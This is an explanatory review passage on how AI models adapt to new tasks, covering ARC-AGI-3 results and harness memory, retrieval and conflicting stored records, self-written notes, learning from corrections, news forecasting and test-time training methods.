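A test of adaptation needs tasks that a model cannot already do from training. Such tasks are hard to find because even a newly invented puzzle may need hardly any adaptation if training included thousands of puzzles built on the same few ideas.

### How tasks stop being new

The ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, illustrate the problem. Each task in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and the official scores came from tasks that developers could not see, so memorising answers did not help.

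*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains how practice can still defeat this design. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar tasks, then check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, this training also prepares the model for them, leaving it little to work out.

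The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its numerical colour code, yet the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The model was almost certainly trained on ARC material, although the trace cannot show how much the model's score depended on it.

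For the third version, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, which it deliberately made different from the public ones. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, two games that take 200 lines each are too similar if a shared program takes 180. This check compares the games only with each other, not with a company's training data, and outsiders cannot measure how far a game is from that data.

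### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. In its prompt, a model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they rely on some very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

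The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed when they first met the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in *a* actions scores

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

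and a model that does not complete it scores zero. With a baseline of 20 actions, a model gets 100% for using 20, 25% for using 40 and 4% for using 100, which is about where the foundation stops the run. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the model completed, and the total is the average over all games.

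A score of 100% is therefore well above what most people would get. The foundation's claim that humans can solve every game means that some testers solved each one, and the baseline leaves out those who gave up. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from logs of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores from March to December 2026

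At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and completing no other levels. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field as of February 2026, lists interactive learning among the unsolved problems.

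ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. In the standard harness, used for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives both scores for that model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both for the models released since.

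| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Scores are comparable only within a column. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a large gain. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on that harness. A November report put its score at 79%, slightly below the December figure.

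The competition used a separate set of games and required programs to run offline, so Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% does not belong in either column.

### Memory as a condition of adaptation

OpenAI studied the effect of the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol was playing badly for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 grids fit. A single late level can take 50 actions, so the model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

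OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model's weights. Sol kept its reasoning from move to move, and a summary replaced the history when it grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

Forgetting does so much damage because a model that forgets a rule has to infer it again, and each attempt can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a model infers a game's rule correctly 90% of the time. If it keeps the result, it has a 90% chance of playing a whole 20-move level by the right rule. If it has to infer the rule afresh and independently before every move, its chance of being right all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, though a model with some notes will do better. The model is equally able to infer the rule in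 both cases and differs only in whether it keeps the result, so in the update rule from the first section, θ is the same and only *m* differs.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this account. On the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off, where it scored 35.2% on the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain probably came from how the harness managed the record of the game. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less ($18,817) than the one that scored 62.7% ($26,098).

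Memory may not be the whole explanation, however. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, but the standard harness deletes it. A model that has learned to keep its plans in private reasoning is therefore mismatched to that harness. Restoring the reasoning, like putting white borders around the solar panels, fixes the environment and leaves the trait unchanged. The experiments do not separate the effect of removing this mismatch from the general benefit of memory.

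ARC Prize plans to keep reporting results from both setups. The standard harness tests whether a model can select what is worth recording without help, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to do. The provider's harness tests the model with the memory its developer designed for it, which is closer to what customers use.

A harness can supply a method of investigation as well as memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% on the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The procedure included replaying, at a higher reasoning effort, any game with a score below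 80 and keeping the better result.

The weights were the same in all three cases, so the harness and its replays account for the difference. But harness designers can study the public games, and the gains may not carry over to hidden ones. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The people who write the harness do some of the adaptation in such a system.

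### What Astra wrote down

On the standard harness, a model has to choose what to write in its notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. They record where objects are, how they interact, and what actions to take in what order, in a shorthand that Astra invented during play. In a game with parts of adjustable length, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes list the grid position of each control and what it does.

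In another setup, Astra could also run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against its observations. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the human testers had no such tools.

Byrnes's critics argued that a model with frozen weights can build on its own written explanations, as Astra did here. It worked out a mechanism, wrote it down in a form it could use quickly and used it as a starting point for later moves. But the rules of these games are short and need only familiar ideas such as length, rotation and position, so Astra's success does not settle Byrnes's doubt about long chains of new concepts.

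Astra also needed little experience. On the provider's harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now describes a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a model that has understood a game generally plays it in about as few actions as a person does.

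The comparison covers only actions. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's remaining disadvantage in these games is mostly what DeWitt calls a cost of plasticity rather than a limit.

### Could practice explain the scores?

An obvious objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a company can still generate thousands of similar ones with grids, keys and levels and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* discusses this risk, and the foundation's policy is to report official scores only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. Outsiders would probably struggle to verify this for a commercial model.

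Practice cannot explain the change in Sol's results when only the harness changed, because its weights stayed the same. Practice could explain a good part of the improvement from one model to the next between March and September. Evidence from the earlier ARC tests makes that plausible, and the published scores don't rule it out.

Even if the companies did train on such games, the model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, because the hidden games share few mechanisms with the public ones. The training would have taught it how to investigate small puzzle games, which is a real but perhaps narrow ability to adapt. The networks of Goddard and colleagues likewise learned a general method for one family of rules after varied training within that family. The objection undermines using these scores to make claims about unfamiliar work in general, such as learning a new employer's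 accounting system.

That step is doubtful even if there was no practice. ARC Prize itself says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player can tell when a level is complete. In the first section's terms, cues are almost perfectly reliable and arrive immediately, which is about as favourable to plasticity as an environment can be. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

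### Invented knowledge in a text

The Context Learning benchmark, by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn from a text they are given, instead of by trial and error. The texts contain knowledge chosen to be absent from the models' training data, such as the law of a fictional country, a new kind of financial instrument or the rules of an invented game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that this choice is meant to make the benchmark measure learning from context rather than recall. Some tasks require the model to apply rules or follow a procedure from the text, and others require it to derive a law from data.

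The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts wrote 31,607 criteria for judging the answers, about 17 per task, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for its task. In February 2026, models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best model solved 23.7%.

These scores look worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion. If a model met each of 17 criteria with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would solve 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, of the tasks. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, in which case the models met fewer than nine criteria in ten. Without results for the individual criteria, readers therefore cannot tell whether a model learned most of an invented legal code or hardly any of it. The strict standard is right for some jobs, since a contract with one wrong clause may be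 useless.

The scores are also ten months old and predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Since March, the best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness has risen from 0.5% to 81.2%. The February scores measure the models of that time and don't establish a limit on what current ones can learn from a text. *CLBench-V*, a separate test from July 2026, requires models to learn from figures, maps and web pages as well as text. The best of the six models tested scored 0.28 out of 1, but the two that led its categories, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-Plus, are not among today's strongest systems.

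### From an inferred rule to a reusable skill

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer one question. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether the same is true of models, using the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task's rule, the model had to write a program that carries it out, judge whether five pairs of grids obey it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

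The five models tested scored between 63% and 89% on the usual task of producing one output grid. They passed all five other uses on only 21% to 58% of the tasks, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points depending on the model. The models' ranking also changed, as Kimi K2.5 was the weakest at producing grids but passed all five other uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

Much of this drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passes each use 85% of the time, with failures falling at random, will pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from difficulty with new uses, Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Testing five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is real but small. Repetition alone would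 have revealed most of the failures in this experiment, so they look more like unreliability than an inability to transfer the rule.

The results on new material are harder to dismiss. The researchers made 50 new tasks by hand, and on these every model passed all five uses between 1% and 8% of the time. At least some of the models had trained on the public tasks, which may account for part of the decline, but the new tasks were also somewhat harder. The only people who tried the new tasks were members of the research team, so there is no proper human score for comparison. The models also belong to the generation that scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and most ran at low reasoning effort, so Astra would not necessarily do as badly.

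Beger and colleagues also found that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. They looked at cases where a model had written a program that passed the task's examples but had then given a wrong answer in another use of the rule. On the public tasks, about four in five of these wrong answers disagreed with the model's own program. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a wrong answer always conflicts with a program that is right in every case. But the finding shows that the model was seldom just applying a slightly different rule consistently.

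But the researchers tested every use in a fresh context, so the model could not see the program it had written when it judged a pair of grids. It had to infer the rule again from the examples, as Sol did after every move. If the harness had saved the program and supplied it with the next question, the model could have run it on the grids and compared the results. The researchers did not test this, so the experiment does not show how many of the contradictions came from poor understanding and how many from having no record of the rule.

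## Retrieval and stored notes

A saved program or note helps only if the harness finds it at the right moment. Getting from a stored text to an answer takes five steps, and an error can start at any of them. Suppose the shop's new 14-day refund window applies to orders placed from 1 March, while earlier orders keep the old 30-day window.

### From a filed page to an answer

First, someone has to store the new policy where the harness can reach it. If the manager announced the change only at a staff meeting, the system can't retrieve it. Next, software splits each document into passages and indexes them. If the split separates "refunds within 14 days" from the heading "orders from 1 March", the passage will seem to apply to every order.

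The third step is the search. A keyword method such as BM25 scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. It may miss the policy when a customer asks "Can I send these shoes back?", because the question never mentions refunds. The usual alternative is to have a model turn the question and each passage into vectors, **q** and **p**, and rank the passages by

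cos(**q**, **p**) = **q** · **p** / (|**q**| |**p**|)

The value is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way, as they tend to for texts on the same subject. This search can match the shoes to the refund policy. But the old and new policies differ in little more than a number, so they score almost the same against any question. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, notes that a stale record can remain highly relevant, so similarity alone can't filter it out.

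The harness then inserts the best passages into the model's input, up to some limit. It may insert only the old policy if the limit is one passage, but it will probably insert both policies if the limit is ten. Finally, the model answers by in-context learning. To answer correctly, it has to identify the two policies, compare their dates and check when the customer placed the order.

### When the text contradicts the weights

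Retrieval works best when someone has recorded the new fact and it reaches the model without a competing text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) paired each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, with a sentence giving a different answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. When the model had already given its own answer in the conversation, the rates fell to about 85% and 84%, and to about 71% for the best-known subjects.

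The instruction had a larger effect than either of these. In a test on 100 of the questions, both models always followed the text when told to use only the document, but followed the same text less than 8% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2026) found that prompts that made open models rely more on the text helped when the text was all they needed, but did harm when the task also required knowledge from the weights.

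These results are mostly good for the shop, since a correct policy page should nearly always override the "30 days" in the weights. But the sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were false, so the same figures also show how easily a wrong page can replace a right answer. The models often had no right answer to replace, as Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document. Still, a model that follows almost any text isn't checking whether that text is reliable, so the people who maintain the document store have to check it.

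Facts that change often may be harder to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability was the most consistent sign that a supplied text would fail to sway a model. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but most of those questions were about stable facts. In *When Facts Change* (2026), Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar report that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between the text and what they learned in training. Larger models detect it, but their answers don't follow their own estimates of whether the fact is likely to change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that give an outdated answer by default even though their weights contain the current one, which a different prompt can draw out.

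### Old and new records side by side

A store that keeps everything will often return both the old and new versions of a fact that has changed. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm the old version does. Their store contained numbered statements, and their prompt included the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. For example, an early statement might be that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd wrote it. Kyd then counts as the correct answer.

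For 74 questions with such a conflict, they gave the model the newest statement and three on unrelated subjects. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer. The correct statement was in the input each time, so the errors did not come from a failure to retrieve it.

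Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions dropped from 45% to 32% when the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, or from about 4 statements to 34. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) proposes having a fixed procedure choose between versions, which is easy when the records carry serial numbers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a statement's age. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the outdated statement often matched what the model had learned in training. The same would be true of a shop's old policy if it was widely known, but a conflict between two invented policies might cause less trouble. Larger current models may also do better, as Qwen3 did.

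Sometimes the assistant still needs the old record. A customer who ordered on 25 February, for example, is still entitled to 30 days under the old policy. *PACMI* therefore keeps outdated records as history, marks them as no longer valid for current decisions, and checks which other records depended on them.

### Notes that the system writes itself

Some systems also write their own records. Mem0, a memory system for AI assistants, has a language model extract facts from a conversation and look up the most similar facts already in the store. The model then adds a fact, changes or deletes an existing one, or leaves the store unchanged. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) maintains a "playbook" of short strategies and warnings. A model attempts the task in one call, examines what went right or wrong in a second, and makes small changes to individual entries in a third. ACE avoids rewriting the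 whole playbook each time because repeated rewriting tends to lose details.

Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a refund on day 20 for the order of 25 February, and a supervisor reverses the decision. A good note would be "orders placed before 1 March have 30 days". The assistant might instead write "the refund window is 30 days", which would override the new policy for orders placed from 1 March onward, or "give this customer a refund", which wouldn't help with other customers. The assistant also has to compare the new note with existing ones, or the correction will be stored alongside the mistaken one.

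Models often fail to recognise that new information has made a stored note out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases in which new information invalidates an old memory without mentioning it. In one case, a user who cycles to work every day later reports a broken leg. The researchers asked whether the user still cycled, made a request that assumed so (a maintenance plan for the bike), and asked for a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. When the old and new information concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the request assumed the old state.

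Chao and colleagues also traced the errors of LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in their test. When new information arrived, LightMem found the outdated entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Each time their own prototype, CUPMem, writes a note, it determines which older notes are still valid. It raised the score of the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of this gain came from questions that mentioned the old state. On ordinary requests like the commuting plan, CUPMem scored 32% and 43% on the two kinds of conflict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without any special memory. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform with a current model.

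### Learning from verdicts and corrections

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) provide the clearest evidence that notes can improve an agent's work. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. Their agents had frozen weights and handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. An agent passed a task if it left the bank's database in the correct state. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents by keyword, so any gain from notes was beyond what ordinary retrieval provided.

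Each agent went through all the tasks four times. The baseline agent kept nothing between attempts. A second agent learned after each attempt only whether it had passed, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and turned it into a rule of the form "when the customer does this, then do that". Software rejected any rule that left out a decisive detail, such as the name of the right card.

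With Mistral Large as the model, the baseline passed 6.4% of attempts. Verdicts raised the pass rate to 10.3%, and corrections raised it to 17.0%. These averages include the first attempt, before the agent had any feedback on the task. With corrections, the agent passed 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

Tablan and colleagues identified 84 tasks that the baseline failed in all four attempts. The agent with corrections solved 22 of these at least once, and the agent with verdicts solved 5. Memory probably contributed a little less than these results suggest, because the baseline would probably have solved a few of the 84 by luck in another four attempts. The agent with corrections also passed three of its 22 on the first attempt, before it had received a correction on them.

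The agent given verdicts learned less than the agent given corrections, but retained what it learned more reliably. After passing a task, it passed again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent given corrections. This may be because it had found its solutions itself, while the agent given corrections was following instructions for tasks it could not otherwise do.

The store may simply have held the answers to repeated questions. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also gave each model the other's notes, and Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Claude's, well above what it achieved with its own. This shows that the notes contained usable knowledge about the tasks, but the 97 tasks were still the same. Late in the first round, an agent's store already held lessons from most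 of the earlier tasks, yet first-round success was no better than the baseline's. The agents learned to handle situations they had met before, which is valuable in a business with recurring requests, but there is no sign that they became better at banking in general. The experiment also used feedback that was always correct and ran each condition only once.

### Rules without labels

Many deployed systems get no feedback on whether their answers are right. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, have a model produce its own feedback by comparing several of its answers. The model answers a question, rewrites it in four ways and answers each version. On problems with a single right answer, the most common answer counts as correct. The model then compares a response from the majority with one from the minority and writes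 two rules, one on what to do and one on what to avoid. For a problem in which Henry and three friends share pizzas, for example, the rules are to count everyone who eats and not to divide by three. For later questions, the harness adds the 30 most similar rules of each type to the prompt.

This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.5% to 87.5% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing the rules at random gave 87.4%, so finding the right precedent hardly mattered there. It mattered more on open-ended finance questions, where choosing rules at random removed about a third of the improvement.

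The method depends on the model being right more often than wrong. If five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being correct and there is only one wrong alternative, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The shop's policy change is a worse case, because a model trained on "30 days" will give that answer to all five versions of the question, and the vote will confirm it. Comparing its own answers can help a model use what it learned in training more consistently, but it can't reveal that the world has changed. The single bit in the banking experiment came from outside the model, so it could contradict an answer that the model gave every time.

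### Missing cases, unwritten skills and wrong precedents

Retrieval works less well when no stored text describes the situation. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a gift that someone else bought with a voucher, and no policy covers this. A search that always returns the top few passages will return the ordinary refund rules, and nothing in their format shows that they don't apply. The assistant then has to reason from the purpose of the rules or ask someone.

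Other knowledge is hard to put into a note. In some of the banking tasks, the agent can fail by not persuading the customer to take a required step. "Persuade the customer" is easy to store, but doing it requires judgement about the person. Even with the essential documents placed directly in the prompt, the best models tested passed only about 40% of the banking tasks. In DeWitt's terms, this is a limit of plasticity, and a better search would not remove it.

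The opposite problem is a precedent that seems to apply but doesn't. Someone returning shoes on day 20 may differ from the customer of 25 February only in the date of the order. In Tablan and colleagues' system, when two verified rules covered similar situations but required different actions, the agent could merge them into one rule with a branch for each, provided that it could observe the difference in the conversation. They acknowledge that a rule general enough to be useful in other situations can also be applied where it doesn't fit.

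Complete records of past solutions carry a similar risk. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bifrost* that such records are tied to the task that produced them and can worsen performance on a different one. To correct for this, they adjust the model's internal vectors during use, in the direction that separates the old tasks from the new one. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

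### Keeping up with the news

The changes so far were small enough to describe in one note. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep up with world events. It replayed the news from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agents had 330 questions to forecast and could search more than seven million articles, but only those published up to the simulated date. They could revise any forecast before moving to the next day, and they learned each question's outcome once it was known.

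An agent could spread its probability over several outcomes. The score for a question was

1 − Σₒ (*p*(*o*) − 𝟏[*o* = *y*])²

where *p*(*o*) is the probability given to outcome *o*, *y* is the true outcome, and the bracket is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. Declining to forecast scores 0. In an example from Goel and colleagues, GPT 5.5 gave the candidates for prime minister of Nepal probabilities of 0.34, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. This forecast would score 0.51 if the favourite won and −0.17 if someone not on the list did.

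GPT 5.5 was the best of the five models, and its top answer was right about 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 17.9% when it received no new articles during the simulation. It rose to 31.2% when the researchers asked each question separately, one day before the outcome, with all the earlier news available and no previous forecast. The news therefore improved accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the separate test, and the agent gained 6.9 points, about half as much, when it updated day by day. Some of the shortfall may come from dividing its attention among hundreds of questions.

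Another experiment suggests that agents tend to keep earlier forecasts even when those forecasts score badly. All five agents started from the weak initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the worst performer. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts. But none of the five reached a score of 0, which they could have achieved by withdrawing every forecast, even though they had access to their negative scores. These models are at least a generation behind the current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

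An agent that could choose its own searches, one after another, was right about twice as often as one that received only the results of a single search for the question's title. All three models tested without notes did worse than they did with them. When evidence was weak, an agent with notes could keep a sensible earlier estimate, while an agent without them often moved its estimate toward whatever seemed plausible that day. But agents also came to treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as established facts, which made later forecasts overconfident.

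## Test-time training: changing the weights for the problem at hand

A stored note changes a model's input, but the model still processes the note with the weights it got from training. Test-time training changes those weights for the problem at hand. This requires a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. A deployed system rarely has the right answers to train on, so the methods differ mainly in what signal they use instead.

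### One update, step by step

Suppose that a model with weights θ₀ receives an input *x*. The system first builds a small exercise from *x* and a loss ℓ, a number that falls as the model gets better at the exercise. It then takes a few steps of gradient descent:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇ℓ(θₖ; *x*)

Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. After the last step, the model answers *x* with the new weights. The system then either restores θ₀ or keeps the new weights for the next input.

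Most systems leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, the system trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The system discards the update by deleting the adapter.

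In 2020 Sun and colleagues adapted an image classifier with a self-supervised task, whose answers a computer can generate from the image itself. *Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. The system rotates the picture and trains the model to state the direction and size of the rotation. The label is always correct because the system chose the rotation. The system then asks the model the original question about the unrotated picture. But this training helps with the original question only to the extent that both tasks depend on the same understanding of the picture's layout. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 2 points on one test, from 42.6 to 44.6, but every other gain on the tests scored out of 100 was below one point.

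Tent, another method from 2020, has no separate exercise. It adjusts the model so that its predictions have lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible answers. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.47 bits, so lowering the entropy pushes an unsure model towards the answer it already favours. This helps if the favoured answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, the update makes the model more confident in its mistake. A classifier could also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with full confidence.

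### Training on the examples in a puzzle

Some problems come with solved examples, which are better to train on. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, each of which has two to seven examples. They started from Llama models that they had fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles of the same type.

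For each test puzzle, the researchers left out one example at a time and trained the model to predict its output grid from the remaining examples, so a puzzle with four examples gave four exercises. They made more by shuffling the examples and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, up to 250 per puzzle. They trained a separate adapter for each puzzle. The model then solved several transformed versions of the puzzle, and the system reversed the transformations and submitted the two most common grids.

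On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the procedure raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%, although the voting over transformed versions may account for part of the gain. With a stronger model from another team, it scored 53.0%. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the score to about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. This combination scored 47.5% on the hidden semi-private puzzles.

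The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a one-billion-parameter model and 80 of the puzzles. With the full method, the fine-tuned model solved about six times as many puzzles as it did without it. Leaving out the transformations reduced the number solved by 55%. Training on each example without the others as context reduced it by 38%, and sharing one adapter among all the puzzles reduced it by 24%. Training therefore worked best when it had the same form as the test. The sixfold gain may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers had tuned their settings on these 80 puzzles.

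On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, a model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its input and 57.8% after training on the same ten. Accuracy rose most on tasks with strict patterns, such as closing brackets in the right order. But it fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on Boolean expressions, which require step-by-step calculation.

General reasoning models have overtaken these ARC scores. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the public puzzles, and the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 came from models that carried their reasoning forward in their input. Test-time training did better on small computing budgets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. A harness that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine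 its answers reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle.

One competition entry, CompressARC, did all its training at test time. Its network had only 76,000 parameters and started each puzzle from random weights. With about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Because it had no earlier training, it could not be limited to familiar tasks in the way the Bayesian account of in-context learning describes. It relied instead on a general, built-in bias toward short descriptions.

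### Searching for one good solution

Other problems have no solved examples, but a program can score any attempt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one such problem at a time, a method they call TTT-Discover. In one case the model had to speed up a routine for graphics processors, and a program timed the routine and checked its output.

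In each of 50 rounds, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 512 attempts. The system scored and stored them, updated an adapter, and picked promising attempts as starting points for the next round. A run cost about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. Here only the best attempt matters, so the method gives each attempt *a* with reward *R*(*a*) the weight

*w*(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / mean of exp(β*R*)

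and makes attempts more or less likely in proportion to *w* − 1. If β is 2 and three attempts score 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.32, 0.32 and 2.36. The update then favours the best attempt and discourages the other two. If all three attempts score 0, every *w* − 1 is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. This helps explain why the researchers restrict the method to problems whose score can improve by degrees, and leave pass-or-fail problems for later work.

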